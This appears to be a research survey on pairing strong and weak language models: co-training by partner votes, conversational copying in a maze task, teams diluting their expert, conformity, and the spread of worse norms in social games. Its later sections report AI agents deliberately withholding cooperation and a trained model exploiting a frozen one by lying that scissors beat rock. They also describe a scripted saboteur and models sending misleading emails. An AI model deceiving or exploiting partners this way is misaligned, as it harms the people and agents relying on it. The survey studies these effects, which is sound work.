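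In *SAT*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that do work as a team. They also found that naively reusing answers doesn't guarantee improvement, because answers collected before one model changes no longer show how the current team behaves. Their method updates the models in turn, limits how much each can change, and evaluates each update with the current team. When they replaced two members of a team of three 4-billion-weight models with 8-billion-weight ones, the team's score rose by 10.4%. Stronger newcomers can therefore help a team that includes a weaker model, although the team score can't show whether they worked at full strength.

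### Learning from a partner's votes

In HACPO, a program checks answers against the correct one, so a weak partner can't teach the stronger model that a wrong answer is right. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) removes that protection by training two models without the correct answers. Each model answers a question several times, and each of its answers gets a reward of 1 if it matches the other model's most common answer and 0 otherwise.

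A model can also train on its own most common answer, but this tends to reinforce its mistakes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes how such a model can settle on a consistent wrong answer, which earns full reward because all its attempts agree. A partner that makes different mistakes can interrupt this process.

Yang and colleagues derive an equation for how a model's accuracy changes on a single question. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> be the probabilities that models A and B answer it correctly. Then

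dp<sub>A</sub>/dt = q(p<sub>A</sub>) × [2V(p<sub>B</sub>) − 1]

The left side is the rate at which A's accuracy changes. V(p<sub>B</sub>) is the probability that most of B's answers are correct. The factor *q* sets the speed:

q(p) = η p(1 − p) E[√(C(K − C)) / K]

Here η is the learning rate, K is the number of answers per question, and C is the number of A's answers that are correct. Since *q* is always positive, A's own accuracy affects only how fast A changes, and B alone determines whether A gets better or worse.

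Suppose each model gives five answers. If B is right 40% of the time, the probability that at least three of its answers are correct is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.32

The bracket in the equation is then 2 × 0.32 − 1 = −0.36, so B pushes A towards a wrong answer on this question, even if A is right 90% of the time. If B is right 60% of the time, its majority answer is correct 68% of the time, and B pushes A towards the right answer.

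B is also learning from A, so the push towards error may not last. If A is right 90% of the time and B 40%, B at first improves about 17 times as fast as A gets worse. By the time B reaches 50% and stops pushing A the wrong way, A has fallen only to about 89.7%, and both improve from then on.

The researchers prove that both models end up always right if their starting accuracies add up to more than 100%, and always wrong if they add up to less. A model trained on its own majority answers ends up right if it starts above 50% and wrong if it starts below. The next table compares the two methods for model A.

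| A's starting accuracy | B's starting accuracy | A trains on its own majority | A trains with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | Always right | Always right |
| 55% | 40% | Always right | Always wrong |
| 45% | 60% | Always wrong | Always right |

In the second row, a weak partner causes a stronger model to fail when it would have succeeded alone. In the third, B is better on this question, though A could still be the stronger model overall. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the other half, and its partner has the reverse pattern, so each averages 55%. Each would fall to 50% if trained alone, because it would become certain of its mistakes, but both would reach 100% if trained together.

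These calculations assume the worst case, in which all of B's wrong answers are the same, so they may overstate the danger of a weak partner. If B's wrong answers are all different, two correct answers out of five are enough to win the vote. A partner that is right 40% of the time would then give the correct target at least 66% of the time, instead of 32%.

The equation also treats each question separately. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so learning a right or wrong answer to one may affect its answers to others.

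### What a stronger model gained from a weaker one

Yang and colleagues used several methods to train a model with 7 billion weights. The scores below are its averages over seven tests of mathematics, programming and science.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| On its own majority answers | 54.9% |
| With a 3-billion-weight model that taught it but did not learn from it | 55.8% |
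| With a 3-billion-weight model, each learning from the other | 57.4% |
| With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, each learning from the other | 58.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.0 points with the much smaller partner and 7.8 with one of about its own size. Choosing the smaller partner therefore reduced its gain by at most 0.8 points. Size may not explain the whole gap, because a partner from another family tends to make different mistakes. The model would have gained 4.5 points without any partner, so the smaller partner added about 2.5.

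The Llama model was equal in size to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but weaker at mathematics. In a separate comparison on three mathematics tests, the Qwen model averaged 73.0% after the two trained together, and the Llama model averaged 63.6%. Training with the weaker partner helped the Qwen model, which scored 71.0% after training on its own votes. Combining the two models' votes at test time did not help, as the combined score was 72.3%, slightly below the Qwen model's own.

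In one version of the paper, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did almost as well after training with a somewhat weaker Llama model as after training with another copy of itself. It scored 48.5% with the Llama model, 48.7% with its copy, and 47.3% when trained on its own majority answers.

Much of this seems to happen because the paired models make different mistakes. The researchers gave pairs of untrained models 500 mathematics problems and counted how often exactly one model was right. This happened on 19.0% of problems when they ran the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, on 24.2% when they paired it with the 3-billion Qwen model, and on 29.4% when they paired it with the 8-billion Llama model. Across twelve training runs, models that agreed less with their partners gained more compared with training alone (a correlation of 0.88). A partner that disagreed at random would not help, because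 its votes would carry no information about the right answer.

Average scores can also hide losses on particular tasks. Yang and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini together with two models that were weaker at the start. Its average score rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, while training on true answers raised it to 51.4%. But it scored 71.8% on MATH-500, below the 74.4% it reached with true answers, and its score on a programming test fell from 72.6% to 72.0%. Most of its advantage over training on true answers came from an unusually high score on a science test. It lost little, if any, of its earlier ability, but its weaker partners may have limited how much it learned on some tasks.

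### When the weaker model only teaches

Training a strong model on a weaker model's judgements is called *weak-to-strong supervision*. The stronger model may copy the weaker model's mistakes as well as learn from its correct answers. In one version of Co-RL, a 3-billion-parameter model taught a 7-billion-parameter model but did not learn from it. The larger model reached 55.8%, which was better than when it trained on its own votes but worse than the 57.4% it reached when the two models learned from each other.

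Yang and colleagues' equation suggests why it may matter that the models learn from each other. Suppose a frozen weak teacher is right 60% of the time on seven questions in ten and 40% of the time on the rest, which is 54% overall. Under the equation, its student ends up always right on the first group and always wrong on the second, for a score of 70%. A student that began at 50% therefore gains 20 points and overtakes its teacher, while one that began at 80% on every question loses 10 points.

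If the teacher also learns from the 80% student, the two models' starting accuracies add up to more than 1 on every question, and both models end up always right. The strong student corrects the teacher before the teacher can lower the student's accuracy much. By this reasoning, a weak partner that can't learn is a greater risk to a strong model than one that can.

In practice, the 7-billion-parameter model showed no such loss, and its average rose with the one-way teacher. But it started at 50.4%, well below what further training could achieve. The calculation would be a better guide to what might happen to a model that already answered most questions correctly, which is where regression would matter most.

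### An earlier version as the weaker partner

A weaker model's mistakes can be useful even if the stronger model never learns to repeat them. In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on worked solutions in the usual way. They then trained it further with its earlier version, from before the worked solutions, as the weaker partner, and kept only the stronger model at the end.

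A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method mixes the two models' logits:

mixed logit = λ × strong logit + (1 − λ) × weak logit

Training then raises the mixed probability of the correct token, which always comes from the solution, regardless of the weaker model's predictions.

Suppose there are two plausible tokens, and the strong model gives the right one 98% and the wrong one 2%, while the weak model gives them 60% and 40%. Ordinary training pushes down a wrong token in proportion to its probability, so the strong model learns little more from this example. With λ = 0.5, the mixture gives the wrong token about 10%. Half of the resulting push reaches the strong model, which is still about 2.6 times the push from ordinary training. Training on the mixture therefore keeps widening the strong model's gap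 between the right token and a plausible wrong one after ordinary training has almost stopped doing so.

The method also chooses training examples by comparing how uncertain the strong model and its earlier version are. It favours examples on which the strong model is still unsure and those on which the two differ, including any where the strong model has become less certain. A drop in certainty may mean that the model is forgetting something it had learned.

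The next table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests after equal numbers of passes through the training data. The last column shows the best of four other methods that Chen and colleagues tried.

| Starting model | Ordinary training | With the weaker version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.4% | 56.3% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.2% | 69.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 66.9% | 72.8% | 70.8% |

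On three mathematics tests with the 4-billion-parameter model, choosing examples raised the average score from 54.4% to 56.3%, mixing in the weaker version's logits raised it to 58.2%, and doing both raised it to 59.9%. Most of the gain came from the mixing. These results are from single runs, and the method uses more computing power per example than ordinary training because it runs two models at every step.

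The earlier version also has to differ enough from the current one. If they are too similar, mixing them just averages two similar sets of probabilities and adds little. In Co-RL, two copies of a model likewise differed less in their mistakes, so they had less to learn from each other. In HACPO, by contrast, a partner's answers could be too different from the learner's own.

The weaker version affects how strongly the model learns from each example but never what counts as correct, so a strong model has no incentive to play down to its partner. In Co-RL, the partner has much more influence because a model earns a reward only by agreeing with it. A strong model can then learn a mistake it would have avoided alone.

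## Imitation and compromise in conversation

A strong language model can also do worse with a weak partner when neither is being trained. It may copy the partner's writing style, or give up a correct answer because others disagree. The pair's score can also fall because the partner gets the next step wrong, even though the strong model does its own part as well as ever. In that case, the strong model isn't playing down. None of the studies below changed a model's weights.

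### The maze study

Davidson and colleagues' maze task shows in the most detail how a strong model copies a weak one. Each maze was a 6 × 6 grid, and each partner's map had about half the cells hidden at random. The models could write to each other in any format for up to 50 turns. Both had to agree on every move, so a strong model could block a bad move but could not solve the maze by itself. Another model then read the conversation and extracted the route.

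The pair's score was

(a − b) / a

where *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance left from the last valid position the pair reached. A pair that gets within two steps of the goal in an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

Much depends on *grounding*, making sure that both partners understand a message the same way. In one conversation between two copies of grok-3, one copy wrote positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The mistake was easy to miss because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), look the same in both systems.

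OpenAI's o3 opened its conversations by defining a coordinate system, giving its position, asking for the missing cells and proposing a next step. The weaker gpt-4.1-mini opened by explaining the map's symbols but didn't define a system for describing positions. When gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied this looser format. It still suggested coordinates but planned only the next move.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether grounding went with better results by having language models label 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. Each partner earned one point for agreeing on the start and goal, one for sharing its map and one for trying to merge the maps. The pair earned up to two more for merging them early, for a maximum of eight. This measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the pair's score. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75 and the rest 0.47, but planning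 ahead brought no benefit without grounding. The researchers adjusted for the models' strength but warn against treating these results as proof of causation.

### Who opens the conversation

The table shows average scores for several pairings.

| Stronger and weaker model | Two copies of the stronger | Stronger opens | Weaker opens | Two copies of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, gpt-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
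| o3, gpt-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| gpt-5, gpt-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| grok-3-mini, gpt-4.1-mini | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| grok-3-mini, gemini-2.5-flash | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| gemini-2.5-pro, gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

In the top row, the drop from 0.88 to 0.77 happens even when o3 opens, so it probably reflects gpt-4.1-mini's limits. Those limits can't explain the further drop to 0.62, because the same two models are paired and only the order has changed. The pair found a complete route in 52% of mazes when o3 opened and 31% when gpt-4.1-mini did.

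o3 copying its partner may explain only part of that difference. When gpt-4.1-mini opens, the pair also goes without o3's careful first message, whether or not o3 then copies its partner. With gpt-4.1 as the partner, it made no difference which model opened. The differences for gpt-5 and gemini-2.5-pro are within the margin of error.

Grok-3-mini is a partial counterexample. In one conversation it proposed a correct move, and gemini-2.5-flash wrongly objected. Grok-3-mini recognised the confusion, compared the two maps again and asked for agreement, and its partner accepted the correction. Its scores with gemini-2.5-flash stayed close to the 0.90 it reached with a copy of itself. But when gpt-4.1-mini opened, the pair scored only 0.42, hardly better than two copies of gpt-4.1-mini, so grok-3-mini's readiness to challenge errors did not make up for that partner's poor start.

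A strong model can also adapt too little. Gemini-2.5-pro tended to write short messages, which worked with a copy of itself but not with the much weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The mid-sized gemini-2.5-flash explained more. When it opened the conversation, it scored 0.71 with the same weak partner, against 0.54 for gemini-2.5-pro. Gemini-2.5-pro would probably have done better with this partner if it had adapted by communicating more simply.

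All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the gpt-5 row suggests that greater strength alone doesn't remove the problem, since a nearly perfect model still scored considerably lower with a weak partner.

### Relay inference

If the opening matters so much, a strong model might be needed only at the beginning. Davidson and colleagues tested this with a method they call *relay inference*. A strong and a weak model talk for two, four, six or eight turns, and then a second copy of the weak model replaces the strong one. They had in mind a company that has to work with someone else's cheap model and wants to pay for an expensive one only briefly.

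A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. o3 had seen only half the map by then, so it could not have revealed the route. Its message set the coordinates and the starting point, which gave the weaker models a clear format to follow.

The researchers think o3 was less useful when brought in late to rescue a conversation because it copied the style it found in the transcript. Another possible reason is that stepping into a wall ends the game, so some conversations may have been beyond rescue by the time o3 joined, whatever style it used. Telling o3 to restate the whole map before its first move would help to separate the two explanations. If late rescues then worked much better, copying was probably the cause.

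### Copying is common and runs both ways

Language models copy partners of every kind, so o3's behaviour may not be a response to its partner's weakness. When o3 started the conversation, gpt-4.1-mini adopted its row-and-column coordinates. Models in the maze study also tended to bring the length of their messages closer to their partner's.

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that the models also matched their users' style, far more closely than people normally match each other, in both grammatical words and content words. The users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they would to another person. In the maze study, each model received its partner's messages in the user role, labelled as written by another agent, so o3 may have treated gpt-4.1-mini partly as a user whose style it should follow.

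Strength or rank alone doesn't determine which model influences the other. In the role-played conversations of *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), such as those between a principal and a teacher, most models moved strongly towards the other speaker's style whichever role they had. GPT models were the exception. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku drew other models towards its use of bold type and its ways of ending a conversation, while Qwen led Gemini to express more appreciation.

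Similar wording is also weak evidence of copying. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) replaced human turns in 707 conversations with turns written by language models. The models' grammar overlapped more with the previous speaker's than people's did, but the models showed no more conditional reuse than people did. A model that favours common sentence patterns will often match its partner without copying. To show that o3 copies a weak partner, a researcher would have to compare its messages after a loose opening with those after a careful one.

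Copying a partner's style affects a model's performance when the model gives up a style that helped it do the task. Switching from bullet points to paragraphs makes little difference, but a model that stops describing the whole map loses information it needs.

### How a team dilutes its expert

A model that keeps its own style may still give way on substance. For teams that discussed a problem and then voted, Pappu and colleagues measured the shortfall from the best member as a *relative synergy gap*:

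gap = (best score − team score) / best score

For ranking tasks, the gap is the team's error minus the expert's error, divided by the expert's error. A gap of zero means the team matched its expert.

A team may fail to find its expert or fail to use the expert it has found. To separate these failures, Pappu and colleagues told some teams who the expert was. How much better those teams did than the others measures how much teams lose by not finding the expert, and the shortfall that remains measures how much they lose by not using the expert. The table gives ranking errors, which count how many places each item is out of position.

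| Ranking task | Expert alone | Team told | Team not told | Cost of not finding | Cost of not using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment after a moon crash | 14.76 | 25.35 | 25.08 | −0.27 | 10.59 |
| Equipment after a yacht fire | 20.00 | 30.59 | 31.83 | 1.24 | 10.59 |
| Candidates for student president | 2.53 | 4.57 | 6.13 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

In both survival tasks, nearly all the loss came from failing to use the expert. In the election task, failing to identify the expert contributed almost as much. Conversation itself did little harm. When all four members of the moon team had the expert's information, their error was 16.22, close to that of one expert alone.

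The transcripts suggest that the teams averaged their members' opinions when they should have weighed them. In one moon discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another model praised this argument, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

If a team averages its members' answers, this gets worse as the team grows, because the expert's share of the average shrinks. Suppose an item belongs in 13th place, the expert puts it there, and everyone else puts it 5th. A team of two would place it 9th, a team of four 7th and a team of eight 6th, so the error grows from four places to seven. In the researchers' tests of teams with two, four and eight members, larger teams did fall further behind their expert in all three tasks, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.59.

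Teams did better when other members deferred to the expert, although in the yacht task no link between behaviour and results was statistically significant. Each model stated a view before the discussion and gave its own final answer afterwards, so comparing the expert's two answers would show directly how far it had compromised.

Instructions can remove much of the loss. An automatic prompt search found a prompt that told the moon team to copy the expert almost exactly, and the team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The compromise was therefore partly a default that a prompt could override, though a team that copies its expert has little reason to hold a discussion.

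### What the 41% figure measures

The same paper's results show losses of up to 41.1% for teams that did not know who their expert was, though the abstract attributes this figure to teams that did. The losses are measured against a very demanding standard, the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly.

| Test | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | At least one member right | Gap, not told | Gap, told |
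|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, academic subjects | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% | 14.4% | 6.5% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 24.2% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% | 20.3% | 5.1% |

Teams that were not told which member was best placed to answer scored at most two points below their best single model on every test except MATH-500. Teams that were told beat their best model on four of the five tests, but they had an unusual advantage because the researchers named the best-placed member separately for each question. A team that always followed the named member would have achieved the scores in the fifth column.

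So the ranking tasks are the main evidence for the claim that teams hold back their experts even when they know who the experts are. Those teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are both small and now old.

### When compromise protects a team

Averaging also weakens bad advice. Pappu and colleagues gave one team member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The teams' results hardly suffered, perhaps because the other members diluted the saboteur's view as they had diluted the expert's. No team in this test contained an expert, so the test doesn't show whether a team could resist a saboteur and still listen to an expert.

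Some yielding can also make a strong agent more accurate. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven models judge whether news claims were true. In one arrangement, a central model combined its own verdict, weighted by α, with those of the six others, each weighted by 1 − α. Each weight was also multiplied by that model's stated confidence.

With GPT-4o, the central model was right 69% of the time at α = 0, 82% at α = 0.75 and 77% at α = 1, where it ignored the others. At α = 0.75, the other six verdicts have a weight of 0.25 each, or 1.5 in total, which is twice the weight of the model's own. If all seven are equally confident, the central model changes its verdict only when at least five of the other six disagree.

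Han and colleagues also found that more densely connected models agreed sooner but were more likely to settle confidently on the same wrong answer.

### Giving up a correct answer

Discussion mixes social pressure with real arguments. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested social pressure without the arguments, on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights and across nine tasks. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a fresh conversation, where seven scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer without reasons.

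The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they wrote out their reasoning first. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, on which this design is based, people conformed about 32% of the time. But other work that the researchers review found that reasoning also makes models less willing to accept a correct consensus.

The models gave way more often on harder tasks. For each model, Soffer and colleagues ranked the tasks by how badly the other eleven models did on them, so that the model's own results didn't affect the ranking. The average correlation between this ranking and a model's rate of giving way was 0.48 (p = 0.002). If the same holds for a strong model among weak ones, it will tend to yield on difficult questions, where its extra skill would help most, and a test made of easy questions would miss most of the damage.

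Lucky guesses may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions on a hard test and guesses the rest from four options. It gets another 15% of the questions right by chance, so 27% of its correct answers are guesses. On an easy test where it knows 90% of the answers, guesses make up under 3% of its correct answers. A model that abandons a lucky guess hasn't lost any skill, and switching may be sensible when seven others agree on a different answer.

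People gave way to a wrong majority less often when they had one ally, about 5.5% of the time, but one ally made no difference to the models on average. Models with at least 27 billion parameters gave way a little less with each additional ally. Without written reasoning, smaller models mostly kept to the wrong answer until its supporters had nearly lost their majority. One supporter may therefore be of little help to an expert in a crowded discussion.

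None of the scripted participants was a weak model, and the tested models had no information about anyone's skill. The models gave way more often when participants were labeled as having a safety credential (19.6% of the time) than when they were described as lacking one (6.2%). A strong model might likewise yield less to a partner it knows is weak, but a safety credential is not the same as competence, so this remains to be tested.

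### Pairs limited by the weaker member

Some pairs do badly even when the strong model neither copies the weak one nor yields to it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared pairs made from two strong models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and two very small ones with about 1 and 3 billion parameters.

| Task | Two strong models | Two weak models | One of each |
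|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Programming | 79.0% | 40.0% | 36.5% |
| Planning delivery routes | 83.0% | 69.3% | 65.0% |

The mixed pairs scored lowest on all three tasks, by 3.5 to 7 points. In the researchers' example, the strong model plans how to find the area of a rectangle that is 8 cm long and whose width is 3 cm less than its length, and the weak model carries out the plan. The strong model's plan is correct and no simpler or worse than usual, but the weak model misreads the step for the width and answers 25 instead of 40.

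Wang and colleagues suspect that weak models can't follow a strong model's complicated instructions. To fix this, they have the strong model estimate from each reply how well its partner has understood, and then give light, moderate or step-by-step guidance. This is deliberately playing down, and it would count as accommodation if it raised the pair's score. As with gemini-2.5-pro in the maze, the problem in these pairs seems to be that the strong model plays down too little.

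### How a passing change could become lasting

If a developer trained o3 on transcripts in which it had copied weaker partners, the looser format might become its default, even with a strong partner.

The choice of training transcripts would matter. If o3 and gpt-4.1-mini opened equally often and the developer kept only the conversations in which the agents found a complete route, o3 would have opened about 63% of those kept, because the conversations it opens succeed more often. This filter would favour careful grounding, but the 37% opened by gpt-4.1-mini could still contain examples of o3 copying its partner. Without the filter, the weaker model would have opened half of the training conversations.

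A direct test would train one copy of a strong model on its conversations with weak partners and another copy on the same number of conversations with strong partners. Both copies would then start new mazes with a strong partner, to see whether the first copy had stopped describing the whole map.

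## When partners' worse norms spread

A norm is a convention about how to treat others, such as telling the truth, sharing fairly or not cheating. Some norms are better than others. For example, a group whose members keep their promises does better than one whose members break them. Norm regression is a lasting shift from a better norm to a worse one.

### Why skill and good conduct are separate

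The less capable partner may behave better. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment with a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cooperated far less than some older kinds of language model.

Such behaviour can be deliberate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote while working together, and found that the uncooperative agents understood the task and chose to withhold help. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, although the task involved no market.

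Greater skill does not reliably make conduct worse either. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li (2026) found that a model's business performance did not predict how often it sent misleading or otherwise misaligned emails, and that stronger models did not single out weaker ones for exploitation. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), high-performing models improved the behaviour of weaker models in mixed groups.

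### When it pays to stop cooperating

The prisoner's dilemma shows when having bad partners makes it worthwhile to give up a good norm. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose a learner plays ten rounds with each partner. A share *d* of the partners always defect. The rest are reciprocators, who cooperate in the first round and then copy the learner's previous move.

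| Learner's policy | With a defector | With a reciprocator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 30 − 30*d* |
| Always defect | 10 × 1 = 10 | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 14 − 4*d* |
| Reciprocate | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 30 − 21*d* |

Always defecting beats always cooperating when

14 − 4*d* > 30 − 30*d*, so *d* > 16/26, or about 62%

It beats reciprocating only when

14 − 4*d* > 30 − 21*d*, so *d* > 16/17, or about 94%

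If 70% of partners always defect and the rest reciprocate, a learner that always cooperates averages 9 points, one that always defects averages 11.2, and one that reciprocates averages 15.3. Reciprocating beats always defecting here because it scores only one point less with a defector and 16 more with a reciprocator.

Longer games widen the gap between the two norms' thresholds. Over 100 rounds, the threshold for giving up unconditional cooperation rises only to 66%, but the threshold for giving up reciprocity rises to 99.5%. Over three rounds, they fall to 40% and 67%, respectively.

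Reciprocity has weaknesses too. If one of two reciprocators defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A learner can also gain by defecting in the last round if it knows which round that is.

These sums show which policy earns most, but training may not find it.

### What happens to language models in such games

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) used these payoffs in one of several five-round games. The three players were copies of the same language model with different instructions. The first was told to be competitive, the second to be competitive and also value cooperation, and the third to win by any means, including lying. The researchers asked the first player yes-or-no questions about its character before and after the game.

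Llama 3.3's score for Machiavellianism, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.36 after it played with the malicious partner. When all three players had the plain competitive instructions, it rose by only 0.06, which was not a significant change. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose by 0.25 with the malicious partner and 0.14 without, gpt-oss-120b's hardly changed, and Qwen2.5's fell slightly in both settings. The second set of questions came straight after the game and the models' weights never changed, so these results don't show that the shift lasted once the malicious partner was gone.

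Training can make a model greedy even without a badly behaved partner. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several models by self-play, rewarding each player for its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first scored more than mutual defection gives, then drifted towards defection. A developer who sees a model become greedy while training with a badly behaved partner therefore can't assume that the partner caused it.

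The researchers' remedy changes the signal that each player learns from. In simplified form, it is

own advantage + β × own recent advantages × partner's advantage

An advantage is how much better an action turned out than expected, and β sets the weight of the added term. This term encourages actions that help the agent's partner when the agent has been doing well, and discourages them when it has been doing badly. This usually produces a form of reciprocity, although two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

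Piche and colleagues also built a game in which two players exchange messages and then divide coins that may be worth more to one player than to the other. The table shows what three kinds of trained agent earned per round. The cooperators had learned to maximise the pair's total score, and the defectors to maximise only their own. The reciprocators had trained with the new signal.

| Agent | With a defector | With a reciprocator |
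|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Defector | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocator | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The same calculation gives similar results here. Among these partners, an agent that always cooperates would gain by switching to defection once defectors exceeded about 42% of partners, while an agent that reciprocates would gain by switching only above about 90%. Both thresholds are rough because scores varied widely between training runs.

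The defectors stayed greedy with partners they had not trained with. When paired with cooperators, they earned 50.6 points a round and the cooperators earned 17.5, whereas two cooperators paired together earned 49.9 each. But the defectors had trained with copies of themselves, so this is not a case of a strong agent learning from a weaker one.

Piche and colleagues came closer to that pairing when they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights against a frozen gpt-oss-120b. The small model learned to exploit the large one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins. Because the large model's weights were fixed, it kept cooperating and lost points. If it had been learning too, its reward would have pushed it to stop trusting this partner. The same kind of learner came to cooperate when its frozen opponent reciprocated.

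### Learning to cooperate from varied partners

An agent may need some uncooperative partners to learn reciprocity. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. These networks choose each move based on the whole history of the game. Each agent played half its games with another learner and half with simple fixed players, each of which had its own random probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round.

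Agents scored better against these fixed players by defecting than by cooperating. In this version of the game, a player gets 1 point for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Since the fixed players cooperate half the time on average, an agent that always defects against them averages 1 point a round, as much as each player gets from mutual cooperation. An agent that always cooperates with them averages 0.

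Even so, the learners came to cooperate with each other. Learners trained only with another learner ended up defecting, and so did learners that were told at the start of each game who their partner was. In Overcooked, telling an agent how skilled its partner was had helped it play better, but here the information removed the need for *co-player inference*, working out a partner's policy from its moves. Cooperation depended on that inference.

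Weis and colleagues traced the reason in three steps:

1. An agent trained only with the fixed players learned to work out each partner's policy and adapt during the game.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. Two extorting agents then trained against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative.

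The agents' weights changed throughout, but nobody removed the fixed players from the mixed pool and continued training the agents. The third step gives a reason to doubt that any cooperation would last without the fixed players. Its two agents trained only with each other, and with one of the two learning algorithms, some pairs moved towards cooperation but later fell back into defection.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

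A few agents that never change their behaviour can change how a whole group behaves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play a naming game, usually in groups of 24. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last few rounds. After the group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always picked another.

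The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter it favoured. In one case, the group switched without any committed agents.

The payoffs do not explain the low thresholds. If a share *c* of partners use the new letter, switching to it pays only when

100*c* − 50(1 − *c*) > 100(1 − *c*) − 50*c*

which requires *c* to exceed one half. The models reacted more strongly than that to a mismatch. After failing in its first round, Llama 3.1 switched letters 97.3% of the time.

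*Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that an even smaller committed minority can change a group's convention if it first moves the group through intermediate conventions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that group size affects conventions unevenly, so thresholds for 24 agents may not hold for thousands.

No letter is better than another, so none of this is norm regression. Ashery and colleagues also left the committed agents in the group, so they did not test whether the new convention would last without those agents.

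De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested whether a group keeps a new view after the stubborn agents who promoted it are removed. Fifty copies of a model took turns choosing between two opinions after seeing what every other agent currently supported. They had no memory, even of their own last choice. With Gemma 3, adding 35 stubborn agents shifted the group's view on how to classify gender, and the group kept the new view after those agents were removed. Even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect on the group's choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels.

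Two numbers explain the difference. Let *m* run from −1, when everyone supports opinion B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The probability that an agent chooses A is about

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its own leaning towards A.

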